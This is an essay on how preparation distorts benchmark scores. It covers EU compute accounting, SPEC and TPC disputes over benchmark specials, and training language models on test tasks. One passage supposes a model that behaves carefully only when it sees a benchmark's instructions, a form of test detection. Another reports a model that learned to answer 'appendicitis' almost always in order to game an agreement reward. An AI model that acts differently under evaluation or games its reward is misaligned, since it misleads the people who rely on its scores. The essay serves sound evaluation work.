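The European Union has had to define what counts as training because some of its rules depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable and to pose systemic risk. Its provider has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total.

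As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the 100 to find the 10. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30 percent.

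The Commission excludes computation used for model evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, and for experiments that contributed only what people learned from them. It therefore counts the 90 rejected samples but not a failed experiment in generating data. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but an experiment that taught the staff how to generate better data may have improved the model as much as the rejected samples did.

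A larger omission occurs in distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model called the teacher. The computation used to train the teacher does not count toward the new model's total. Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^25 operations, generating private training data with it takes 10^23, and training the new model on that data takes 10^24. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^24, about a ninth of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a teacher that was well above the threshold.

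A developer can distill a model from a more powerful "teacher" model and leave the teacher's training compute out of the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this the distillation loophole in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of the compute used to train R1. Casper et al. supported counting the teacher's compute, as a draft of the EU guidelines did, but the European Commission dropped this from the final version.

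Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends before the system is finished, with two main exceptions. They exclude free, openly available resources, whose history is often hard to trace, and work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to avoid it. They admit that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that a company uses in several models, so they propose an itemized report that describes each activity and shows how the developer calculated its cost. They also want separate thresholds for money and computation, because a developer can avoid the heavy computation of generating data by paying more for people to write it.

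The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since August 2, 2026. The threshold may need updating sooner than the counting rules. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The EU total has a more basic limit for someone reading a test score, because it covers only work done before a model's release. If a developer gets better results by letting the model reason for longer, the total does not change. The guidelines also do not divide the total among the model's uses.

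### Does general training belong to any one test?

A developer might object that none of the work of general training should be counted toward a particular test, because the model was trained to serve millions of people and would have been trained even if the test had never existed.

When a model will answer many questions, leaving out the cost of training barely changes the monetary cost of a test. Suppose training cost $500 million and the model will answer 500 billion questions. Each question's share is a tenth of a cent, so the share of a 500-question test is 50 cents.

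The argument is much weaker for narrower preparation, because n should include only the questions that the preparation helps with. The million dollars spent on tax examples should be spread over tax questions, even if the same model also writes billions of emails. The same goes for training on tasks that resemble a test, which may help with few questions outside it.

Even for general training, the objection deals only with cost. Everything the model learned is available for each question, even if the cost of training is divided among billions of them. A score may therefore reflect the model's earlier practice more than its ability to handle something new.

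In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that developers can produce high skill at almost any task by supplying unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited experience, even if the system can do little else. Skill alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

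Suppose two systems each solve 80 percent of a new kind of puzzle. They began with similar knowledge, but the first practiced on 100 puzzles and the second on a million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A buyer who only needs those puzzles solved has no reason to prefer it, but one who expects a different kind of puzzle every month has a reason to, because the second system might need another million examples each time.

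Some researchers sympathetic to this approach see problems with it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) raises the practical difficulty of deciding which kinds of prior knowledge are relevant and how to weigh them against experience. Language models make this harder still, because there is no agreed way to work out how many practice puzzles a million pages of text are equivalent to.

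An evaluator can still control the last stage of preparation. If the evaluator invents a game with unfamiliar rules, none of the models will have practiced it, although their earlier training will differ. The evaluator can give each model the same ten examples, then give them 100, and see how much each one improves.

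## Optimizations that help only the benchmark

A company can also prepare for a benchmark by changing the product it sells. Benchmarks are meant to encourage changes that also help customers. A change that helps only the score is called a benchmark special, and both the TPC and SPEC now forbid it. It has been difficult to tell the two kinds of change apart, because the same change can be useful to one customer and worthless to another.

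### Matrix300 and cache blocking

SPEC released its first benchmark, a set of ten programs, in October 1989. For each program, testers divided the running time on an old minicomputer, the VAX 11/780, by the running time on the machine being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

One of the programs, matrix300, did little except multiply matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, a single line of the program took up 99 percent of its running time, so any improvement to that line would speed up the whole program.

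The improvement was cache blocking. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, a small, fast memory, and fetches the rest from slower main memory. A program that multiplies two 300-by-300 matrices uses each number 300 times. If it works through the whole matrices in order, the cache may discard a number before the program needs it again, so the processor may have to fetch the same number up to 300 times. With cache blocking, the program works on small squares of, say, 30 by 30 numbers and does as much as it can with each square while it is in the cache. It then uses each number 30 times per fetch, so ten fetches are enough. The arithmetic stays the same, but the processor spends much less time waiting for main memory.

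KAP, a product from Kuck & Associates, rewrote programs in this way automatically. Case reported in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992) that it could raise the matrix300 ratio at least fivefold. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a fivefold gain on one program raised it by about 17 percent. The textbook supplement describes an improved compiler that made matrix300 more than nine times as fast and had almost no effect on eight of the other programs. A ninefold gain on one program raised the overall score by about 25 percent.

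Readers could see the jump without inside information by comparing the ratios for individual programs, as SPEC encouraged them to do. Case did not consider it cheating. Cache blocking was an important advance that helped in many real settings, but matrix300 carried so much weight that the score exaggerated its benefit. John Mashey took a similar view in *Re: gcc as benchmark?* (1995), where he distinguished compiler writers' "frenzied efforts" to crack benchmarks from the "natural improvements in compilers" that had made matrix300 obsolete.

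Another weakness was that the program's input data were constants in its source code, and so available to the compiler. An aggressive compiler could have done most of the calculation during compilation, before the clock started, leaving the program little to do during the test. This would have been precomputation, much like the database summaries in TPC-D.

SPEC responded in January 1992 by replacing the original ten programs with a set of 20. It dropped matrix300, though some of the other programs still multiplied matrices. It also moved all the input data into disk files, which a compiler does not read. SPEC still allowed cache blocking. One IBM workstation scored 40 percent lower on the new floating-point programs than on the old ones. Case complained that many vendors kept quoting the older scores because they were usually higher.

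### Oracle's discrete transactions

In the summer of 1992, Oracle announced version 7 of its database, along with new results on the TPC-A and TPC-B benchmarks. That August, Levine (1992), an engineer at Oracle's rival Tandem, posted an analysis titled *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* to several online newsgroups. Levine noted that the TPC-B result on one DEC computer had risen from 153 transactions per second with version 6 to 315 with version 7. Part of the rise probably came from general improvements to the database, and Oracle had also changed how the test looked up accounts. But Levine drew attention to a new option called discrete transactions, and quoted Oracle's manual to show what it did.

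When an ordinary Oracle transaction changed a record, the database stored both the new value and the old one. It used the old value to reverse the change if the transaction failed, and to give consistent answers to long queries. Suppose a bank starts adding up all its accounts at noon, and a customer moves $500 from one to another at 12:05. If the query has counted the first account but not the second, it could count the $500 twice. Oracle avoided this by showing the query the balances as they stood at noon, without making the customer wait.

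Bjorklund (1992) explained in *Re: Oracle and discrete transactions* that the database kept a discrete transaction's changes in memory until the transaction was ready to finish, then recorded them in a log and applied them. The database did not store old values, and if the transaction failed before it was ready to finish, the database discarded the changes. This method took fewer instructions and kept records locked for less time.

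But the option came with severe restrictions. Levine listed eight, including these:

- A transaction failed if it tried to use the same record twice, because it could not see its own changes.
- It could change each block of the database, the unit in which records are stored on disk, only once. Programmers therefore had to know how the records were physically arranged.
- A long query failed if it reached a record that a discrete transaction had changed since the query began. The bank's noon total would have ended in an error message.
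- A transaction could not add a new department and then an employee who belonged to it.

According to the manual, the database still wrote a discrete transaction's new values to its log, so finished transactions could survive a crash. *Re: Discreet transactions?* (Green, 1994) reproduces a message in which the consultant Richard Finkelstein wrongly told readers that discrete transactions did no logging at all.

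TPC-A and TPC-B made small, simple updates and ran no long queries, so these restrictions hardly limited Oracle in the tests. TPC-A still needed a workaround, because its transaction has to read the new account balance after updating it, which a discrete transaction could not do directly. The testers used a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, to fetch the balance.

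People disagreed about the option from the start. Devine (1992), replying to Levine, thought Oracle had invented it for the tests and had broken the spirit of the rules but probably not the letter. But Devine also suspected that a more general "lite" transaction might be worth having.

The dispute reached the wider press in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the option solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, Standish argued that the option kept just enough of the database's protections to pass TPC-A, and that very few customers, if any, could use it in a working application. Oracle accused Standish of defamation and trade libel. Oracle said it had followed the TPC's rules and that the option suited customers who specialized in transaction processing. Tech Monitor also reported a rumor that Tandem was financing Standish.

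Oracle was right about the rules. Shanley recounts that they required commercially available software but did not mention benchmark specials. Hal Berenson, an engineer at DEC, which sold a competing database, disliked the option but agreed with Oracle about the rules. In the newsgroup thread *Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, Berenson (1993) wrote that several parties had looked for a violation in the results and that the only challenge had failed.

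The best defense of Oracle's discrete transactions came in the same thread from Torbjornsen (1993), a researcher who had never used Oracle's database. Torbjornsen compared them to "field calls", a similar mechanism that IBM had introduced in 1976, nine years before Datamation published the DebitCredit benchmark. IBM can't have built field calls for that benchmark, so somebody must have needed them.

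### What the TPC decided

In September 1993 the TPC passed Clause 0.2, which bans anything in a tested system, including its pricing, that mainly serves to improve the benchmark result "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications". It took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to have its option judged under the clause and withdrew all of its results by that October. The TPC therefore never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. (The same controversy led the council to require approval by certified auditors before publication.)

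The version of the clause in TPC (2010), the rules for the later TPC-C benchmark, contains eight questions for judging a suspected special. Several apply well to discrete transactions, including whether the feature has restrictions that limit its use outside the benchmark, whether it fits poorly into the larger product, and whether it demands unusual skill from programmers. Others concern whether the vendor documents and promotes the feature, whether its price is unusual, and how many customers use it. A feature can be judged a special without failing on every point, because the council decides according to the "clear preponderance" of the evidence.

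Discrete transactions would probably have failed this standard. Oracle had documented them, but they were highly restrictive, worked against one of the database's main selling points and required expert knowledge. Finkelstein reported never meeting anyone who used them. Evidence that even a few banks relied on them would have made the case much closer.

### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor. SPEC distributes its programs as source code, so a better compiler raises a machine's score. Processor makers such as Intel write their own compilers.

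In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to many old results. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at more than 2,600, mostly from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. The note concerned xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. In the note, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with narrow applicability. SPEC did not describe the transformation or explain how it was discovered.

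The published results show the transformation's effect fairly clearly. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers, each with two 60-core Intel processors of almost the same design. The newer server had faster chips and a version of the compiler without the transformation. It scored higher on nine of the ten integer programs, as expected, but markedly lower on xalancbmk.

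Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the transformation could raise the overall integer score by 9 percent. That score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if xalancbmk alone accounted for the gain, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast. For a buyer choosing between two servers 5 percent apart, a 9 percent gain would have been enough to reverse the order.

SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the transformation, but it left the old ones in its database "for historical reference". SPEC did not say in its note that these results broke the rules, although some headlines called them invalid. It does mark results as non-compliant in other cases, such as when Supermicro reported that one of its own servers had used an unsafe compiler option (SPEC, 2023). Intel had already removed the transformation from its compiler by the time the notes on its results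 appeared, which led ServeTheHome to suspect that the parties had settled the matter some time earlier.

### How SPEC now tests for specials

SPEC released SPEC CPU 2026, its next set of processor benchmarks, in May 2026. Rule 1.4.2 of its run rules defines a benchmark special as a method that is "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" and does not reasonably apply to real programs that other people wrote independently. The rule sets out four tests, labeled A to D.

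Test A looks for evidence against a method. The method is a special if anyone demonstrates one of the following:

1. **Signature detection.** The method switches on when it recognizes something specific to SPEC, such as a benchmark's name or the folder it is in.
2. **Embedded benchmark material.** The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, inputs or outputs, or a partly translated copy of the program.
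3. **Information from the benchmark alone.** The method depends on something that its developers could have learned only from a SPEC benchmark before compiling it.

Without exceptions, the third item would cover a lot of ordinary tuning. SPEC therefore allows testers to try different compiler settings on the benchmark and keep the best. It also allows checks of hardware properties, such as cache size, while a program runs.

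Test B requires evidence in a method's favor, namely at least one independently written, real-world program, or part of one, that the method makes more than 1.75 percent faster. The tester runs the code ten times with the method and ten times without it, then compares the median times. A program that normally takes an hour would have to finish in just under 59 minutes.

| What the evidence demonstrates | Outcome |
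|---|---|
| Test A only | Benchmark special |
| Test B only | Not a benchmark special |
| Both | Tests C and D decide |
| Neither | Tests C and D decide |

Tests C and D call for judgment. A method does worse on C if the conditions that trigger it are so specific that real programs are unlikely to meet them. It does better on D if it works on very different pieces of code or if the developers of a widely used community compiler have accepted it. A gain on a small program written just to demonstrate the method also counts, but less than a gain on real software. Any fixed numbers built into the method should be close to optimal for at least one real program. SPEC must be able to inspect the source code and inputs behind this evidence, and nobody may alter a real program to make it resemble the benchmark.

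The threshold in test B is low. A method that more than doubled the speed of a benchmark and made one other program 2 percent faster would pass unless someone also demonstrated test A. SPEC seems to have foreseen this, because its committee may still review a method that passes test B but appears to fit the definition of a special.

SPEC defines a method as a single optimization with only the parts it needs to work independently, so vendors can't hide a narrow trick inside a useful improvement. If a compiler update contains ten good optimizations and one that recognizes the benchmark xalancbmk, SPEC can judge the last one separately.

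### When a narrow improvement becomes illegitimate

A benchmark is of little use if it never leads anyone to change a product. Berenson argued in 1993 that TPC-A and TPC-B had made databases roughly ten times better at handling simple queries, recovering from failures and moving data to and from disk, and that nearly every customer had benefited.

In a 2007 blog post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, Berenson admitted that every database product, including DEC's, had features inspired by the TPC's tests, and that some had fairly narrow uses. DEC's rule had been to add such a feature only if some class of real applications could use it, but it had pushed the limits within that rule at every opportunity. Berenson was not neutral, since DEC competed with Oracle and had lobbied for the ban on specials, but the admission is more credible because it also counts against DEC.

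If every vendor did this, a feature can't be illegitimate just because a test inspired it. Clause 0.2 refers to a feature's "primary purpose", but purposes are hard to prove, and a customer gets the same benefit whatever the engineers intended. IBM's field calls and Oracle's discrete transactions worked in much the same way, although only Oracle's engineers could have had the benchmark in mind.

Narrowness is not a good enough reason either. Torbjornsen was annoyed by people who assumed their own application was typical. A phone company that makes thousands of tiny updates a second, and runs its reports on another machine, might gladly accept every restriction on Levine's list. Berenson asked how a vendor could prove that a feature was genuine, and how many customers would be enough. Shaw (1993), a database user, replied that a test should show only what customers could do with their own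 databases. But Berenson had already pointed out that customers do use features that only one vendor offers.

It is better to judge an optimization by what its gain depends on. Cache blocking would have worked just as well if SPEC had changed every number in its matrices, because it depends only on how matrix multiplication works. According to SPEC, Intel's transformation depended on knowledge of one program and its data. A user converting other documents with other software had no reason to expect the same gain, so SPEC was right to reject the transformation.

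Discrete transactions fall between these cases. The gain depended on short updates, which banks and phone companies do make. But it also depended on nobody running a long query at the same time, and the benchmark didn't test that condition. Oracle could fairly have published 315 transactions per second as the speed of a restricted mode for a particular kind of customer, but the figure was misleading as a measure of the database most customers would use.

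The TPC's standard is slightly stricter than SPEC's. Clause 0.2 requires that a significant number of users in the relevant market could plausibly adopt a feature, while under SPEC's test B one real program is enough. If a single phone company had used discrete transactions successfully, the option might have passed SPEC's test and still failed the TPC's. The TPC's standard suits a buyer who wants to know what a typical customer will get, while SPEC's gives engineers more room to introduce a technique before many people use it.

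A legitimate method can still make a score misleading. *The Case For Compilers* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports that a newer version of LLVM, a widely used compiler, made one SPEC CPU 2026 program 63 to 129 percent faster, depending on the machine, while most of the other integer programs barely changed. ServeTheHome could not determine the cause but did not suspect foul play, and a large gain on one program is not proof of a special. If the gain is as unrepresentative as the one on matrix300, SPEC can replace the program without accusing anyone.

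Benchmarks also become less useful over time. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second in 1990 to 3,692, a factor of 111. Shanley attributes this partly to better products, including fixes for problems the benchmark had exposed, and partly to vendors learning from one another how to run the test. Berenson thought that by 1993 vendors had little left to learn from the two tests and that the TPC should retire them. When a benchmark is new, the easiest way to raise a score is often to fix a fault that affects everyone. Once vendors have fixed those faults, more of the remaining gains are likely to come from exploiting peculiarities of the test.

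### Applying the tests to an AI training method

SPEC wrote its rule for compilers, but an evaluator could apply the same tests to a method for training AI models. Suppose a benchmark consists of 400 questions about companies' annual reports. A developer notices that its model often takes a figure from a table and misses the footnote that corrects it. The developer writes a program that generates thousands of artificial reports with corrections in the footnotes, and trains the model on them. The model's score rises from 61 to 74 percent.

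Under test A, the evaluator would check whether the model behaves differently when it sees the benchmark's standard instructions. If it reads footnotes carefully only when those instructions are present, the training has produced a form of signature detection. The evaluator would also search the artificial reports for passages, questions or answers from the benchmark. A model trained on such material could store it in its weights, much as a compiler could contain pieces of a SPEC program.

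Suppose the evaluator finds neither problem, but notices that every artificial report has its correction in the third footnote. The benchmark happens to put corrections there too, while real companies put them anywhere. The developer could have learned from any accountant that footnotes matter, but only from the benchmark that the third one does, so that part of the method meets test A.

For test B, the evaluator needs questions written by people unconnected with the benchmark. An accounting firm supplies 400 questions that its staff have asked about real reports. The model answers 58 percent of them correctly without the training and 66 percent with it, so the training as a whole passes test B.

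SPEC's threshold of 1.75 percent would be too low here. On a score of 61 percent, it amounts to about one percentage point, but with 400 questions, the random selection of questions alone produces a standard error of about 2.4 points. Running the model ten times would average out the randomness in its answers but would not reduce this error. Giving both versions of the model the same questions can reduce it when comparing them, but the evaluator would still need to raise the threshold or, to detect a one-point gain, use many more questions.

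The evidence now supports both A and B, so under SPEC's rule the case would go to tests C and D. The evaluator can avoid much of that argument by treating the footnote's position as a separate method, as SPEC's definition allows. The developer moves the corrections to random footnotes and retrains the model. The model's benchmark score falls from 74 to 70 percent, while its score on the firm's questions stays at 66 percent.

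Of the original 13-point gain, 9 points came from learning to read footnotes and 4 from learning where they appear in this benchmark. The developer can fairly claim the 9 points, even though the benchmark inspired the training, because the accounting firm also benefits from a model that reads footnotes. The other 4 points come from an optimization that helps only on the benchmark.

This check is harder to run on a model than on a compiler. A tester can usually switch off a compiler optimization and rerun the program within hours, but removing one ingredient from a model's training means repeating at least part of it. It also requires access to the training data, which developers rarely give to outsiders. An evaluator without that access can still run test B by writing new questions and placing the corrections in different footnotes.

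## Training a model for the test

The developer in the footnote example trained its model on artificial reports that resembled the benchmark's without copying its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It means using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, usually by having the model practice on similar material. It does not include showing the model the test's own questions. The three researchers consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

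General training is like a pupil reading widely about the French Revolution. If the pupil then spends a month answering past exam papers in the same format and under the same time limit, that is like training on the test task. Getting hold of this year's paper would be contamination. A classmate who has read just as much but has never seen a past paper might run out of time and get a lower mark, although a few weekends of practice would close the gap.

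In programming, the equivalent of the exam is SWE-bench, a widely used test that *SERA* (2026) describes. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 popular Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that failing tests pass, without breaking tests that already passed. A model gets general training by reading a lot of public code. It trains on the test task if it also repairs thousands of reported problems in other projects, with similar tests to check its work. If its training data include the programmers' own fix for a SWE-bench problem, the result is contaminated.

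Training on the test task can also be less direct. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed examples of instructions and answers into the first stage of training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of training text and compared their benchmark scores before choosing one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses benchmark questions and answers to select a model's training texts.

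### Why newer models scored higher

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how much of the apparent progress in language models came from this kind of preparation. They tested 56 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions about many school and university subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. They split the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task.

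Newer models also tend to use more computation in training, so the researchers had to separate its effect from that of a model's age. They fitted this formula to the scores:

**A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r**

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computation used to train it. Below a threshold of computation set by c, models do no better than guessing, which gives a score of r (25 percent on MMLU, where questions have four options). Above it, accuracy rises at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computation. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

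The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. On MMLU, the newer models went from leading by 7 points to trailing by half a point, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Their lead on GSM8K also disappeared.

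Two more experiments tested this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave one copy of each older model practice and gave another copy none. The practiced copies gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, but the lead disappeared once both copies had further practice.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. Testers usually run two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, without showing the model a list of options, and check which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead on these benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the lead, because the questions themselves had not changed. The newer models had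 mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Equal practice did not remove every gap. On five harder benchmarks, the newer models again led before practice. Practice eliminated their lead on two, GPQA and MuSR, and reduced it on a third, BBH, to 1.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But it cut the lead by only 19 percent on MMLU Pro and by 33 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and both gaps remained significant. The gap on MMLU Pro may have persisted partly because most practice questions had four options, while those in MMLU Pro have ten. When the researchers reduced MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard problems.

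These numbers are out of date. The newest model in the study is from June 2024 and the largest had 70 billion weights, while Kimi K2.7 Code, a 2026 model, has a trillion.

### Later tests of equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately on practice data for each benchmark, then checked how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better. Without this preparation, two benchmarks put an average of about 76 percent of the pairs of models in the same order. With it, the figure was about 88 percent. (The researchers report these as rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.)

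Zhang and colleagues call a model's score after preparation its potential. But more agreement does not prove that the new rankings are right. Suppose one developer has made its model exceptionally good at math. If an evaluator gives every other model the same math practice, the results will understate the first model's advantage for people who use the models as released.

The adjusted scores also depend on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small model's accuracy on a set of math problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections supplied its 1,000 training examples.

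Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. After practicing on that question, the model practices on the test's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Every model gets the same training, which addresses the concern that practicing on the test's questions is contamination. In a check on math problems, models also did almost as well on questions the researchers had kept out of the practice.

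Wang and Heckel applied this method to a math model with 7 billion weights and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further. In published scores, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost vanished, except for a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 model, which kept its advantage. A stronger model's outputs may therefore teach a model something that practice on the test's format does not.

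Rewarding agreement can teach a model to repeat one answer. When Wang and Heckel left out the question with a known answer on a medical diagnosis test, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 percent of the time, so its answers agreed almost perfectly. They also warn that agreement is a poor guide to whether code is correct. They have not yet extended their method to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

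### How developers prepare agents

A list of questions and answers is not enough to train an agent, so developers build practice environments. A typical one contains a copy of a software project, a request for a change and a program that checks the result. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps from its more successful attempts.

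*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a general move from benchmarks used only for testing to environments where models can also train. An early example, SWE-Gym, had 2,438 tasks from real projects. *SWE-Universe* (2026) aims to produce such environments by the million. Reinforcement learning in its environments raised a small Qwen3 model's score from about 32 percent to 42 percent on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests coding in several programming languages.

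Developers can also make synthetic problems, for example by asking a model to plant a bug in a working program. The original program serves as the correct answer. Or they can distill a stronger model by training only on its attempts that pass the checks.

Careful developers screen practice tasks for contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 practice tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such screening can catch copied or paraphrased questions, but it does not make the score comparable with that of a model that has had no practice on such tasks.

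### How far the gains carry over

The value of this practice depends on whether the model also improves on tasks that other people wrote. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* by training Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. Of these, 1,000 involved changing existing software and 700 involved completing a piece of work by typing commands. The model received a reward of 0.25 for passing 3 of 12 checks on the requested work, but nothing for passing all 12 if it broke something that had worked before.

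The model then took six tests by other authors:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the tasks involve | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Fixing problems in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Adding large features to existing software | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Hard command-line work | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder, longer command-line work | 1.4% | 12.1% |
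| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the last two versions of Terminal-Bench came out, so they can't have copied the tasks from those benchmarks. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, the two tests that used a scaffold it had not practiced with.

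Mehta and colleagues read the model's work from before and after training to see what had changed. Before training, its failed attempts at DeepSWE typically passed 86 percent of the checks on the requested work. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed all 137. Another task asked for a program to decompress files, but there were no compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor to make some. The researchers conclude that the training taught the model to finish and check its work, and added little to its knowledge of programming.

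This is good evidence of transfer within programming, but the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, and they ran each test only once. The gain on SWE-Marathon is from one solved task to five. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 31.0 percent on the public leaderboard but 26.5 percent in the researchers' own run, so a single run can be several points off. The researchers also had no comparison model with the same amount of training on other tasks, so the results don't show how much of the gain depended on these particular ones.

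All six tests also consist of technical work that a program can check, much like the training tasks. As evidence of transfer from less similar tasks, Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group, in which training on office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

An evaluator can't predict transfer just by comparing the training material with the test. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) measured how similar the two were in meaning, and the correlation with the gain from training was only 0.112, which was not statistically significant. Instructions for building a web page and for writing a decompressor have few words in common, but both jobs go better if the model checks its work.

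### When practice for a test helps users

If targeted training makes a model better at finishing software, customers benefit, and it seems perverse to penalize the model for that training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

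For programming, this objection is largely right. Customers ask models to change software without breaking it, so a model that has practiced this is a better product. Practice with multiple-choice questions is worth much less, because people rarely ask a model to answer them outside a test. The developer should have to show a gain on tasks that other people devised, as with SPEC's test of wider benefit.

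Readers can draw the wrong conclusion about where a model's skill came from, even when the skill is real. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K was useful to anyone who wanted math problems solved and couldn't train a model. But it was poor evidence that developers had found a better way to build models, since the older models caught up after the same practice.

### Three remedies

**Equal preparation** is most useful to someone who plans to train a model further. Suppose a hospital wants software to sort referral letters. Without further training, model A sorts 78 percent correctly and model B sorts 66 percent. After both are trained on the same 5,000 letters, A gets 81 percent and B gets 86 percent. The hospital should choose B if it can do the training and A if it can't.

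Training a model for the test also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time to train their models and 400 to test them. In a smaller trial by Wang and Heckel, ordinary training made an evaluation take 32 times as long, while their own method made it take 6.6 times as long. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to train their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with practice data.

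In return, equal preparation may give developers less reason to train for the test themselves. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game. If moving up one place is worth more than the training needed to overtake the next model, some developer always has a reason to train more. But practice has diminishing returns, so overtaking a rival takes far more training once the evaluator has given every model a lot of practice. In a case study of Qwen2.5 models, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking at first. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668.

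That last figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data, so it shows only that the effort would be very large. Chen and colleagues also assume that a more capable model always scores higher than a less capable one after the same practice. Without that assumption, the final ranking isn't guaranteed to be right.

**Unfamiliar tasks** are useful to a reader who wants to know how a model performs on something new. Writing fresh questions of a familiar kind, as GSM1k did for GSM8K, can expose memorized answers but does not remove the benefit of practice. Newer models' lead on GPQA and MuSR disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice, even though both benchmarks were thought to be free of contamination. The evaluator therefore has to change the task itself, as in the earlier example of a game with unfamiliar rules. Once the evaluator publishes such a task, developers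 can build practice environments for it, so it stays unfamiliar only for a while.

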